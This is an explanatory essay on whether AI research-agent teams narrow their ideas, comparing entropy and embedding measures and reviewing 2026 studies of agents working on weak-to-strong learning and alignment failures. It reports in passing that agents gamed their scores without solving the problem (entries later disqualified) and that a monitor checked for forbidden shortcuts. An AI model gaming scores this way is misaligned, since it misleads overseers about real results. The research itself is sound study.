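# Can AI-assisted research escape formulaic directions? Idea diversity in automated science and the researcher's role in setting direction

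## What does it mean for automated research to narrow?

Automated research is scientific work in which AI systems carry out most of the steps a researcher would otherwise do. A research agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that proposes an idea, writes the code for an experiment, runs it, reads the result and decides what to try next. An agent team is several research agents working on one problem in parallel. Most of the work so far is in machine learning, where an experiment is a computer program and another program can score it within minutes.

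Research narrows when its ideas come to cover fewer kinds of approach. An agent can run hundreds of experiments in a few days, but many of them may be alike. Narrowing can happen within one project, when agents drift towards the same few methods, or across a scientific literature, when many researchers with similar tools come to ask similar questions. The same measures can be used for both, but evidence that one is happening is not evidence that the other is.

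### One cycle of a run

The simplest version of automated research has a single agent. In the loop that He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study in *Beneath the Diff*, the agent reads a summary of its earlier attempts and a program that trains a small model. It then proposes one change, described in a sentence and written in code. The computer runs the changed program, keeps the change if the score improves by more than a small margin for noise, and otherwise restores the old version before the cycle repeats. Repeatedly changing a method to raise a measured score is called score-climbing here and "hill-climbing" in the papers.

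Agents that work as a team can also share memory. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), five agents searched for training methods that would correct a known fault in a small language model, such as sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken belief. Four other agents first surveyed the literature and wrote up each published method as a recipe. Each of the five then read the survey and the current scores, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up the top one as a short paper without results. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate evaluator scored it on test data that the agent could not access. The agent posted the score and a copy of its code, then began the next cycle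 with an empty conversation and a file of notes on what it had already tried. A run ended after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stopped rising.

The posts go to a forum that every agent can read, and a leaderboard ranks all the methods by score. Both are meant to save work by letting an agent extend another's program instead of writing its own. They also show every agent the same leading method at the start of every cycle.

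### Novelty, diversity and quality

Novelty is how far one idea is from existing work, while diversity is how much the ideas in a set differ from each other. If nine agents all propose the same unpublished method, each idea is novel but the set has no diversity. If they instead propose nine different textbook methods, the set is diverse but nothing in it is new. In both cases, we still don't know the quality of the methods, meaning whether they work.

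People treat these as the same partly because they usually judge ideas one at a time. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, object that such judgements reveal little about how repeated use of AI affects the breadth of a field. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, similarly argue that each idea from a source may look sound even though the source keeps finding the same kind of gap in the literature.

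Quality is also distinct from diversity and novelty. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals from different language models and found high average quality both in models with varied output and in those with repetitive output. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran two extra searches in which agents could pursue only ideas that a language model rated as novel enough. The novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In a later audit by simulated conversation, the more novel method was much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Two cases are too few to show how often novelty improves a method, but they do show that a more novel method is not always better.

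### Counting ideas by family

The usual measure for agent teams starts from a list of method families, meaning categories of approach such as self-training (a model learns from its own labels) or data filtering. Someone sorts each idea into a family and works out the share p of ideas in each. Shannon entropy then summarises the spread in one number:

H = −Σ p log2 p

The sum is over all families, and H is measured in bits. H is zero when every idea belongs to one family and highest when every family has the same number of ideas. Idea entropy is H applied to research ideas.

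If nine agents are split 5/2/1/1 over four families, the family with five agents contributes 5/9 × log2(9/5), or 0.47 bits. The family with two contributes 0.48, and the two families with one agent contribute 0.35 each. The total is about 1.66 bits, roughly the same as for three equally used families. Nine agents in nine different families would give log2 9, or 3.17 bits.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner report an entropy near 0.4 bits late in some of their runs, where the maximum for their eight families is 3 bits. A set with 92% of its ideas in one family and 8% in another has an entropy of 0.40. They calculated the figure over a moving window of eleven consecutive methods, and a ten-to-one split in such a window gives 0.44. However, the published value is an average over seven runs, so some runs may have been stuck entirely in one family while others were still fairly mixed.

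The measurement also depends on which ideas are counted. Wen, Qiu and colleagues introduced the term "entropy collapse" in this setting in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 experiment, to mean that parallel agents converge on a few directions. They measured entropy across all agents active at a given moment. That entropy cannot exceed 3.17 bits with nine agents or 2.32 bits with five, however long the list of families. Part of a fall in entropy could therefore come from agents finishing their work. Wen and colleagues drop the points where fewer than five agents remain, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

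Normalised entropy divides H by its maximum, log2 of the number of families on the list, so it always lies between 0 and 1. This puts lists of different lengths on the same scale, but sometimes makes them look more comparable than they are. The 5/2/1/1 team scores 0.83 on a list of four families and 0.48 on a list of eleven, even though the agents' choices are the same in both cases.

Entropy is also blind to which families are full. Eight agents on self-training and one on distillation (training one model to imitate another) have exactly the entropy of one on self-training and eight on distillation. Total variation distance catches the difference. It compares two distributions P and Q over the same list:

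TVD = ½ Σ |P − Q|

The result, here 7/9 or 0.78, is the share of ideas that would have to change family for one distribution to match the other. Chen, Zhao and Cohan use this measure to compare AI ideas with those in published papers. But it needs a reference set, does not show which set is broader, and counts a move between similar families the same as a move between very different ones. None of the three measures reflects variety within a family.

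### Comparing the texts themselves

One can do without a list by comparing what the agents wrote. A text embedding is a long row of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way, and cosine distance is 1 minus that. For N ideas, with each embedding z scaled to length one, the average pairwise distance is the following, as *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) writes it out:

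D = 2/(N(N−1)) × Σ (1 − zᵢ·zⱼ), summed over all pairs

Tang and Yang define exploration breadth as the average distance between the ideas in a set. If the distances between three ideas are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, their exploration breadth is 0.4. They separately measure exploration distance, which is how far an idea lies from the average embedding of the papers the agent started with. Ideas can therefore be far from the starting papers but close to each other.

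Because D is an average, two dense clusters of ideas far apart can have the same D as an even scatter. The Vendi score instead estimates the effective number of distinct ideas in the set. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) collects 21 diversity measures and finds that the name Remote-Clique refers to a sum of distances in one paper and to a mean in another.

A deeper worry is that embeddings may respond to features of a text other than its ideas. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cites findings that longer texts have more similar embeddings whatever their subject, so an agent that writes at length may look repetitive. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) shows how little a related measure, the cosine between the average embeddings of two sets, can reveal. Two ways of searching a subfield returned sets of papers with only about 3% overlap, yet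 the cosine between them was 0.87, almost the same as the 0.88 between random halves of the papers on a single topic. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four embedding models on solutions to math problems and found that cosine distance did not reliably detect differences in approach beneath differences in wording with any of them.

By contrast, Chen, Tong and colleagues asked five experts to make pairwise comparisons of diversity among research proposals. Average cosine distance matched the experts' judgments 81% of the time, and the Vendi score 87%. I think the results diverge because embeddings capture large differences in subject but miss finer differences in approach. If so, that would be a problem for studies of agent teams, where the subject is fixed and the question is how much the approaches differ.

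### The list and the labeller

Differences in wording can also make similar ideas look varied. He et al. followed their single-agent loop for 300 cycles. The accepted changes stayed as varied at the end as at the start when measured by the number of characters that differed, but their entropy across nine kinds of change fell from about 2.5 to 1.7 bits (1.76 to 1.18 nats). Late in one run, the agent raised a warm-up setting from 200 steps to 240, made other small adjustments of the same sort, then lowered the setting to 220.

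Family counts detect this, but the result depends on how the families are chosen. He and colleagues re-sorted the same changes using other lists of categories. Entropy fell by 0.42 nats with four broad categories, 0.58 with their own nine, and 0.79 with 17 fine ones. It also fell when they regrouped the categories at random, so the narrowing is not an artefact of one list. But because the drop nearly doubled from the coarsest list to the finest, its size means little unless the list is reported too.

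An AI model often does the sorting. In the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Claude drew up the families from a literature review and assigned the methods to them, and the agents under study were also Claude, so a distinction that Claude tends to overlook could be missed at every stage. Human checks help. In the study by He and colleagues, three people labelled 300 of the changes, and the fall calculated from their labels, from 1.72 to 1.21 nats, was close to the automatic result. Chen, Zhao and Cohan compared their AI labeller with two of the paper's authors and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 and 0.81 on the two sets of categories, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They measured agreement on the same 150 papers they had used to refine the categories, which probably inflates the figures.

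### The other entropy collapse

In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, "entropy collapse" means something different. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and those probabilities have their own entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines the model's entropy as the average of this entropy over the positions in its responses. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes collapse as training having concentrated the probability on a small subset of tokens. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

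That collapse happens to one model's word choices during training. The collapse of idea entropy happens to a team's choice of methods while it works, even if the underlying model stays the same. Making the words more random does not necessarily make the ideas more varied. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its words, and when He and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 1.2, the final entropy over kinds of change was 1.24 nats instead of 1.18.

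### When convergence is right

Any search with a limited budget has to divide it between exploration, which is trying options whose value is unknown, and exploitation, which is refining the best option found so far. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, interprets high entropy as exploration and low entropy as exploitation. A fall in entropy is therefore not in itself a problem, because a team that has found the best method should stop trying the others.

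Li's own experiment looks like a case of this. Two agents ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam video. Their entropy rose and fell in cycles, and over the campaign the agents converged on V-JEPA 2, one of six available pretrained vision models. Li also trained 172 randomly drawn configurations, and the best ones all used V-JEPA 2 too. Because random sampling doesn't favour any model, the agents had probably settled on the right one, at least among the six.

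Other runs settle too soon. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) started the same agent eight times from the same point on one programming task. The runs' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, and large gaps remained after much more computing. The weaker runs had levelled off even though other runs found better solutions. To see where each run had searched, the researchers had a language model describe what each program does and then judge which descriptions were most alike. They compared descriptions instead of code so that a shared coding style would not be mistaken for a shared approach. On the resulting map, most runs stayed within a small region of similar solutions, which the researchers call an idea basin.

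Within a single run, a search that has collapsed can look identical to one that has found the best possible answer, because in both cases entropy is low and the score has stopped rising. For reinforcement learning, *Long-MDR* (2026) counts a lasting fall in entropy as collapse only if the reward has also levelled off. This rule excludes models that are still improving, but it doesn't separate collapse from a search that has reached the best possible answer. A rising score doesn't show that narrowing is harmless, either. In the loops that He and colleagues studied, the score kept rising as the kinds of change narrowed, and by cycle 300 the gains inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times those on tests the agent had never seen.

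## What happens when a team of agents is given no directions?

In April 2026 Wen and colleagues ran the same search with two teams of agents. Each agent in the directed team started with its own rough suggestion of where to look, while those in the undirected team received none. The undirected agents soon converged on a few method families, and their team finished with a clearly lower score.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

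The agents worked on a problem from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). The researchers expected future AI systems to do work too complicated for people to check, so people's feedback would be unreliable. They had no such system to experiment on, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the future system.

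Their experiment takes three rounds of training. The researchers train the small model on correct answers and test it. The small model then labels new examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers train the large model on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it can do under ideal conditions.

The large model might just learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped for better because a large model already picks up much of the relevant knowledge in pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text. The labels then only need to bring that knowledge out. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far this succeeds:

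PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

Suppose the small model picks the better of two chat replies 60% of the time, and the large model picks it 80% of the time after training on correct labels. If the large model reaches 70% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered half of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.5. Its PGR would be 0 if it only matched the small model's 60%, and negative if it did worse.

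On language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the performance gap between GPT-4 and a teacher at the level of GPT-2. They recovered nearly 80% after adding a training term that favours confident predictions. Results were particularly poor for reward modelling, where a model learns which chat replies people prefer.

Wen and colleagues chose one of these difficult tasks. Their teacher model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and their student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The performance gap between them is large, yet one training run takes less than two hours. The test data came partly from the same collections of chat replies as the training data and partly from two other collections.

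Before the agents started, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. These were training on all the weak labels, training only on the high-confidence ones, drawing out the strong model's own judgement without labels (unsupervised elicitation), and training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one. The best result was a PGR of 0.23, which would raise the student in the example above from 60% to 64.6%.

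### Two teams of nine

Each team had nine copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. Every agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with helper code for training models and the code for the human-tuned methods. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and exchanged programs through a shared store. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the sandboxes, so each agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. Nobody told the agents what order to work in.

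The directed and undirected teams had the same problem to solve, but only the directed team's agents were each given a different direction. The researchers described these directions as "very ambiguous and short" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 454*). One was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's own summary, gives two more: use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, and reweight the training data. The directions didn't specify methods or experiments, so the agents devised their own.

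The directed team reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days. It used about 800 agent-hours and $18,000 of computing and model fees, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. According to Anthropic, the undirected team improved more slowly and finished at almost three times the human result, which works out to a PGR a little below 0.69. In the example with a 60% teacher and an 80% ceiling, the directed team's student would score 79.4%, and the undirected team's just under 74%.

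So even the team that narrowed did far better than the two researchers, but that comparison favours the agents. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to build on. The agents also had more time than the researchers' 112 hours (two people working eight hours a day for seven days). The comparison between the two teams is fairer because both had the same model, tools and task.

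To track how varied the ideas were, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families: self-training, ensembles (combining several models), distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, changes to the loss function (the quantity that training minimises), unsupervised elicitation, curriculum (the order in which a model sees its examples), use of the model's internal states, evolutionary methods, and "other". At each step they calculated the entropy of these families across the agents still running. The undirected team's entropy fell quickly as its agents concentrated on self-training and a few other families, while the directed team stayed spread out.

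Some of that difference was by design, since the agents started with nine different directions. It is more surprising that they stayed different, because they could read about every success on the forum and download the code behind it. A short suggestion at the start was enough to keep the team from converging.

Entropy calculated step by step can miss variety over time. If all nine agents tried self-training one day and distillation the next, their entropy would be zero on both days, even though the team had explored two families. A low value therefore means the agents were working on the same thing at the same time, but the team may still have tried a wider range of families over the whole run.

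The researchers also checked whether the agents were just adding more and more tricks. They tracked the length of the code, the length of a pseudocode version, and a complexity rating from Claude. All three rose with PGR early on. Later, PGR kept rising while complexity hardly changed, probably in part because the agents often removed components one at a time to see which ones mattered.

### Vague directions, specific ideas and fixed workflows

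Wen and colleagues chose short, vague directions after trying other arrangements. They saw the same patterns across many development runs but did not confirm them at full scale, so these findings are weaker evidence than the main comparison.

In one variant, Claude wrote a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, and the agents that worked from it scored much worse. Many of the ideas sounded well founded but failed in practice, and agents kept using computing time on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have switched to something else. The pool was also heavily skewed towards a few approaches, again including self-training. Further rounds of sampling, verification and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it.

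Claude wrote the pool before the agents had any results to copy, so the forum can't have caused this skew. At least part of the tendency towards self-training must come from the model or from how the researchers asked for ideas, although shared results may strengthen it once a run is under way.

The variant is less informative about whether vague directions are better than specific ones in general, because it changed how detailed the starting points were and also had Claude write them. Good specific ideas from people might have done better, although Chen and colleagues later started agents from human-written ideas and saw no gain in scores.

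Agents did worse with fixed workflows than with none. In the workflow the researchers tested, an agent had to propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a quick check, train in full, analyse the results and start again. Even if the idea rested on an untested assumption, the agent went on to full training. Without prescribed steps, agents often tested the assumption in a small experiment first and trained in full only if it held.

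The researchers also compared ways of sharing results. Agents did best when the system copied every finding into their own sandboxes, where they could browse and come across useful results by chance. With a keyword search or a separate search tool, they found only what they thought to ask for. Copying every finding also gives all the agents the same material to read, which might make their ideas more alike. If it does, the starting directions were strong enough to outweigh this effect in the directed team.

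People chose the problem, the measure of success, the two models and the data, and they wrote the agents' starting code. Clark therefore understates the human role in describing proposing the directions as the only meaningful part of it. But the directions were the only human contribution that differed between the two teams, and they took very little effort to write.

### The methods the agents found

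Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods the agents discovered, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. They call most of the agents' ideas intuitive and simple. One of the simplest, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student for two passes on the half of the examples the teacher labelled most confidently, then for three gentler passes on all the examples.

Another method, EM Posterior, reached 0.78 by correcting the weak labels before training on them. It prompts the untrained strong model to pick the better reply, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. It also estimates how reliable the weak teacher is on each kind of example, then combines these estimates with the strong model's answers using Bayes' rule.

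Suppose the teacher prefers reply A, and on examples like this one it chooses correctly 70% of the time whichever reply is better. If the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better, the corrected probability for A is

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

The label now gives B the higher probability. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method uses its predictions to help re-estimate the teacher's reliability, then corrects the labels again. All of this depends on the strong model already rating one answer as more likely than the other. If it gives A and B equal chances, the result is 0.7 for A, and the teacher's label doesn't change.

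The researchers describe certain other ideas as "alien", and their example is Overlap Density, with a PGR of 0.75. This method throws away half the training examples and keeps the teacher's labels on the rest. To decide which examples to keep, it starts from the strong model's embeddings and gives each example four scores:

- how well a simple classifier, trained on other examples, can predict the teacher's label from the embedding;
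- how many of the nearest examples have the same label;
- how crowded that neighbourhood is;
- how close the teacher's confidence is to a moderate level, about 89%.

The method takes a weighted sum of these and keeps the top half, balanced between the two possible answers. The rationale for the confidence score is that very high confidence in a teacher may come from a superficial cue, while a teacher with very low confidence mostly adds noise.

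The name and the aim predate the experiment. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) proposed "overlap density" to explain when weak teachers succeed. Some examples contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model can use, and a hard pattern, which only the strong model can learn. The weak model uses the easy pattern to label these examples correctly, and the strong model can learn the hard pattern from those labels. The strong model can then apply this to examples that contain only the hard pattern.

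Shin and colleagues also published an algorithm for finding such examples. It treats examples on which the weak model has low confidence as hard-only, sets them aside, and searches the rest for those that most resemble the hard-only group. The agents' recipe does not compare examples with that group, so it may mainly be selecting examples whose labels are likely to be right.

That makes "alien" too strong a word for the whole idea, though it may suit the particular mixture of four scores. The agents probably took the goal from the literature and worked out their own way to reach it. Wen and colleagues write that people can still understand all the agents' ideas, and that checking them takes far less time than coming up with them would.

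### How much one pair of runs can show

Wen and colleagues ran one team per condition, so their results can't show how much a second undirected team would differ from the first. The 90% confidence bands on their entropy plot come from repeatedly resampling the agents within a team, and measure only how much the entropy depends on which agents are in the sample. The agents in a team also aren't independent, because they read each other's posts.

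Other experiments give mixed evidence about how much results vary by chance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that when researchers at Arcadia Impact repeated a run on a different task with one agent fewer, the new team tried equivalent strategies. But when Cai and colleagues started single-agent runs from an identical point, the final scores differed widely. The score of a nine-agent team should vary less, because it is the best score that any member reaches. A gap of almost 0.3 in PGR is large, but without repeated runs nobody can say how often chance would produce one.

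It is also unclear what caused the gap, because the directions gave the agents advice as well as spreading them out. Suggesting interpretability tools, for example, tells an agent that such tools might work. The highest-scoring of the five published methods, at 0.93, begins by searching the strong model's internal states for a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, which is close to that suggestion. This may be a coincidence. But because the team's score is that of its best agent, one good hint out of nine could account for much of the advantage, even if the variety itself contributed little.

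Running more teams could separate the two explanations. All nine agents on one team might get the same good hint, while each agent on another might get a different direction chosen at random from a long list. The team with random directions should do nearly as well as the original directed team if variety matters most, and the team with the single hint should do nearly as well if the advice matters most.

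The score of 0.97 is probably too high. Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the researchers say the test set was "essentially" a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. Each score depends partly on luck, so the best of many tends to be higher than the method's true performance. Suppose a method has a true PGR of 0.90 and its measured PGR varies with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of 100 evaluations would average about 0.975. Chen and colleagues give the same warning about their own best scores, each the highest of roughly 150.

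This bias probably affects the comparison with the human researchers more than the comparison between the teams, because both teams had unlimited submissions and luck should have raised both scores. The agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified those entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

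A better check is to try the methods on data not used in the search. Burns and colleagues had also tested against correct answers many times during development, but they held out GPT-4 and about half of their language tasks throughout. Wen and colleagues held out two datasets, one for judging solutions to mathematics problems and one for judging computer code. They then tried two of the discovered methods on both, changing only the methods' numerical settings.

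The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human-tuned result for code. The gains on chat data therefore weren't only luck, since chance alone would not produce 0.94 on a new kind of task. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. That method relies heavily on the strong model's judgements before any training, which are much poorer for code than for mathematics. How well a method transfers seems to depend on which of the strong model's abilities it uses.

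These tests compared two methods, not the two teams, so they don't show whether a directed team finds methods that transfer better. It might, because it searches more widely, or it might only find methods that fit the chat data more closely.

The researchers also tried one method at production scale, on chat data with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. The research post identifies the method as EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78, so the trial did not test the method that reached 0.97. Anthropic nevertheless describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also calls it the best.

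EM Posterior failed because, on the production data, the untrained model had only weak preferences between the two replies, so combining them with the teacher's labels changed very little. Wen and colleagues suspect the preferences were weak because they had the model answer with a single letter, A or B. Letting it reason before answering might produce stronger preferences, but they had not yet tried that.

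## Does it help if human researchers choose the direction?

In April, the directed team got both a range of starting points and advice from people who knew the problem. Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested the two separately in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (the study of five-agent teams described earlier, under its original title). They started some teams from ideas written by experienced safety researchers. These ideas made no detectable difference to the scores, whether a whole team shared one or each agent had its own.

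### Ten failures and one score

Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures, or ways a model behaves contrary to what people want. The failures include sycophancy, deception, power seeking, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). All ten are widely studied and have public tests. For each failure, a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model of two to seven billion parameters. The teams proposed 1,601 methods in all.

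The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks, measuring how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed on each. This resembles PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect result. The overall score is the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that closes 60%, 60% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 33%, while one that closes 60%, 60% and 0% scores zero. A method also fails if it clearly damages the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

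### Thirty ideas from 28 people

To get human ideas, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They chose the failure they felt most confident about and had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training objective, the data and a way to generate it. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each proposal. The participants produced 30 ideas on seven of the failures, including seven for jailbreaks and six for deception, but only one for power seeking.

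The ideas served as a baseline and as a starting point for new runs. For the baseline, the researchers implemented each proposal faithfully, trained the model three times with different random seeds and scored the results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues report that the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67%. The margin was much smaller on deception, where the agents' best method closed 82%. Anthropic describes that as 20% better than the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed about 68%.

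Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. The human contributors submitted a proposal and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents saw a score after every attempt and made roughly 150 attempts per failure, and having that many attempts also inflates their best score. In a later version of the abstract, Chen and colleagues call the human methods "one-shot". They add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

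The scoring rule made the lack of feedback a greater disadvantage for the human contributors. An idea scores zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement, however well it works on the others. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. An agent that gets a zero can see which benchmark caused it and adjust the method, but the human contributors could not. The best human proposal for deception describes its training settings as "starting values to tune". The baseline therefore compares the humans' first drafts with methods that agents could revise after seeing their scores.

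Agents did produce finished work cheaply. Each cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human contributors earned $150 an hour. At those rates, a five-agent team beat the best human idea for about $130, excluding computing costs, while a single eight-hour human proposal cost up to $1,200. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

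The best human idea for deception and the agents' best method were similar. Both train the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question, using the model's own answers as training targets. The human version focuses on prompts where the model gives in to pressure. The agents' version adds pairs of examples that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model learns to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everything. Both proposals cite the same earlier paper on this kind of training. This is only one example, but if experts and agents read the same papers and arrive at the same mechanism, an expert's idea can't add much as a starting point.

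### Thirty guided runs and thirty unguided

Chen and colleagues next gave each of the 30 ideas to a new team. All five agents in the team received the full proposal, with instructions to implement it faithfully and then improve it. They could bring in other ideas, and after giving the human idea a fair trial, they could switch to a different mechanism if it clearly did better.

Another 30 teams, split the same way across the same failures and models, chose their own directions. The guided and unguided teams reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers to find good methods for these problems.

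This result is narrow because the unguided teams also had plenty of human ideas. Both groups read the survey of published methods, most of which people had invented. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison tests only whether it matters who sets the direction, not whether human ideas help. It doesn't test variety either, since every agent in a guided team started from the same proposal.

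### One idea or five

A smaller experiment did test variety. It used jailbreaks on one target model, Phi-4-mini, with seven teams of five agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received no human idea. In the second, all the agents on a team shared one idea, and each team had a different one. In the third, each agent had its own idea, and the researchers drew five of the seven jailbreak proposals at random for each team.

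The researchers tracked idea entropy across eight method families. Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits, and teams with one shared idea began at 1.5. These values are equivalent to using about 3.7 and 2.8 families equally (2 raised to the power of the entropy), so the four extra ideas added less than one family even at the start. Some of the human ideas may have belonged to the same family, and agents with the same idea were already trying several families early on.

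The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, or roughly four per agent. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to 1.3 families. The teams' average scores never differed clearly, though the unguided teams finished highest.

Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to this convergence. If they are right, the experiment shows that different starting ideas do not keep a team varied, but leaves open what a team would gain if it stayed varied, because none of these teams did.

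The agents also had good reason to abandon these ideas. The best of the seven closed only 10% of the gap, so an agent that tried its proposal and then looked at the leaderboard would soon see something better. The experiment might have gone differently on deception, where the best human idea was far stronger. It also isn't fully independent evidence, because the larger comparison included seven guided and seven unguided teams on jailbreaks too, and these may well be the same runs.

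### How alike the methods became

The ten main runs narrowed too, though to a different approach for each failure. In the sycophancy run, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique published in 2023. In the power-seeking run, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair. The jailbreak methods combined ordinary safety training with edits to the internal direction that controls refusal.

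The agents could still change course. For jailbreaks and for concealing uncertainty, they began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and switched to preference optimisation around the middle of the run, once it scored better. Methods also varied within the dominant approach. About three quarters of the sycophancy methods used activation steering, which shifts a model's internal state while it generates an answer. The winning method used it to produce cleaner training examples, a kind of progress that is missed when counting only broad approaches.

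Chen and colleagues report no correlation between how broadly agents explore and how well they score. Averaged over the ten runs, normalised entropy stayed near 0.5 and drifted down slightly, while the best score so far kept rising. But a best-so-far score can't fall, so its rise doesn't show whether variety was useful. A better test would be whether, among teams working on the same problem, those that explore more broadly finish with higher scores.

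The study's appendix is more favourable to exploration, concluding that the exploratory phase is the productive one because teams reached about 0.8 of their final score in the first quarter of the run. But diminishing returns could produce the same pattern. If a team drew 150 methods at random, with scores in a bell curve around zero, the best of the first 37 would average about 80% of the best of all 150. This would happen even though the team explored just as widely at the end as at the start. In the real runs, average entropy hardly fell, so the first quarter was not much more exploratory than the rest.

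Idea diversity differed widely between problems. Most teams settled on a single mechanism partway through, but those working on privacy violation, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end. They closed 57%, 40% and 96% of the gap, which is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the others. Jailbreaks seem to be at the opposite extreme, with an entropy of 0.4 bits out of a possible 3, or 0.13 when normalised, far below the average of 0.5. Some of that difference comes from the measurement, because the researchers used a window of 11 methods in the jailbreak experiment and 41 in the main runs. Even so, they probably tested five different ideas on a problem where agents narrow more than usual.

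### Why the April and August results differ

| | Wen and colleagues, April | Chen and colleagues, August |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Nine agents, Claude Opus 4.6 | Five agents, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Problem | Learning from a weaker teacher | Well-studied alignment failures |
| Guidance | A short, vague direction for each agent | A full proposal, shared or one per agent |
| Prepared material | Code for earlier methods | Survey of published methods |
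| Teams per condition | 1 | 30 with a shared idea or none; 7 in the jailbreak experiment |
| Extra variety | Lasted | Gone within about 20 methods |
| Effect on score | Higher | None detected |

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because both are compatible with lasting variety being useful. The April team stayed varied and scored higher, while the August teams lost their extra variety almost at once and scored the same. It is unclear why a sentence of vague direction kept the agents' ideas varied for days when a full proposal did not.

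One likely reason is that a vague direction still applies after an idea fails. An agent told to use interpretability tools can discard one method after another and still be following its direction, whereas the August instructions allowed an agent to move on once a specific proposal had failed. Work on permanent roles supports this explanation. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten parallel agents with identical prompts produced the equivalent of 41 equally sized clusters of ideas. In an older set of runs, a single generalist agent produced 39 and a team of specialists produced 74. Extra agents alone added little, so the roles probably account for most of the difference.

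A direction also leaves agents plenty of choice. According to *IdeaTaste* (2026), agents given a direction reach the areas that human researchers work on but still propose different ideas within them. But asking only for something different may be too little guidance. Cai and colleagues told some copies of an agent to pick a different approach from the current one, and in their analysis treated these copies as interchangeable with copies that had no such instruction.

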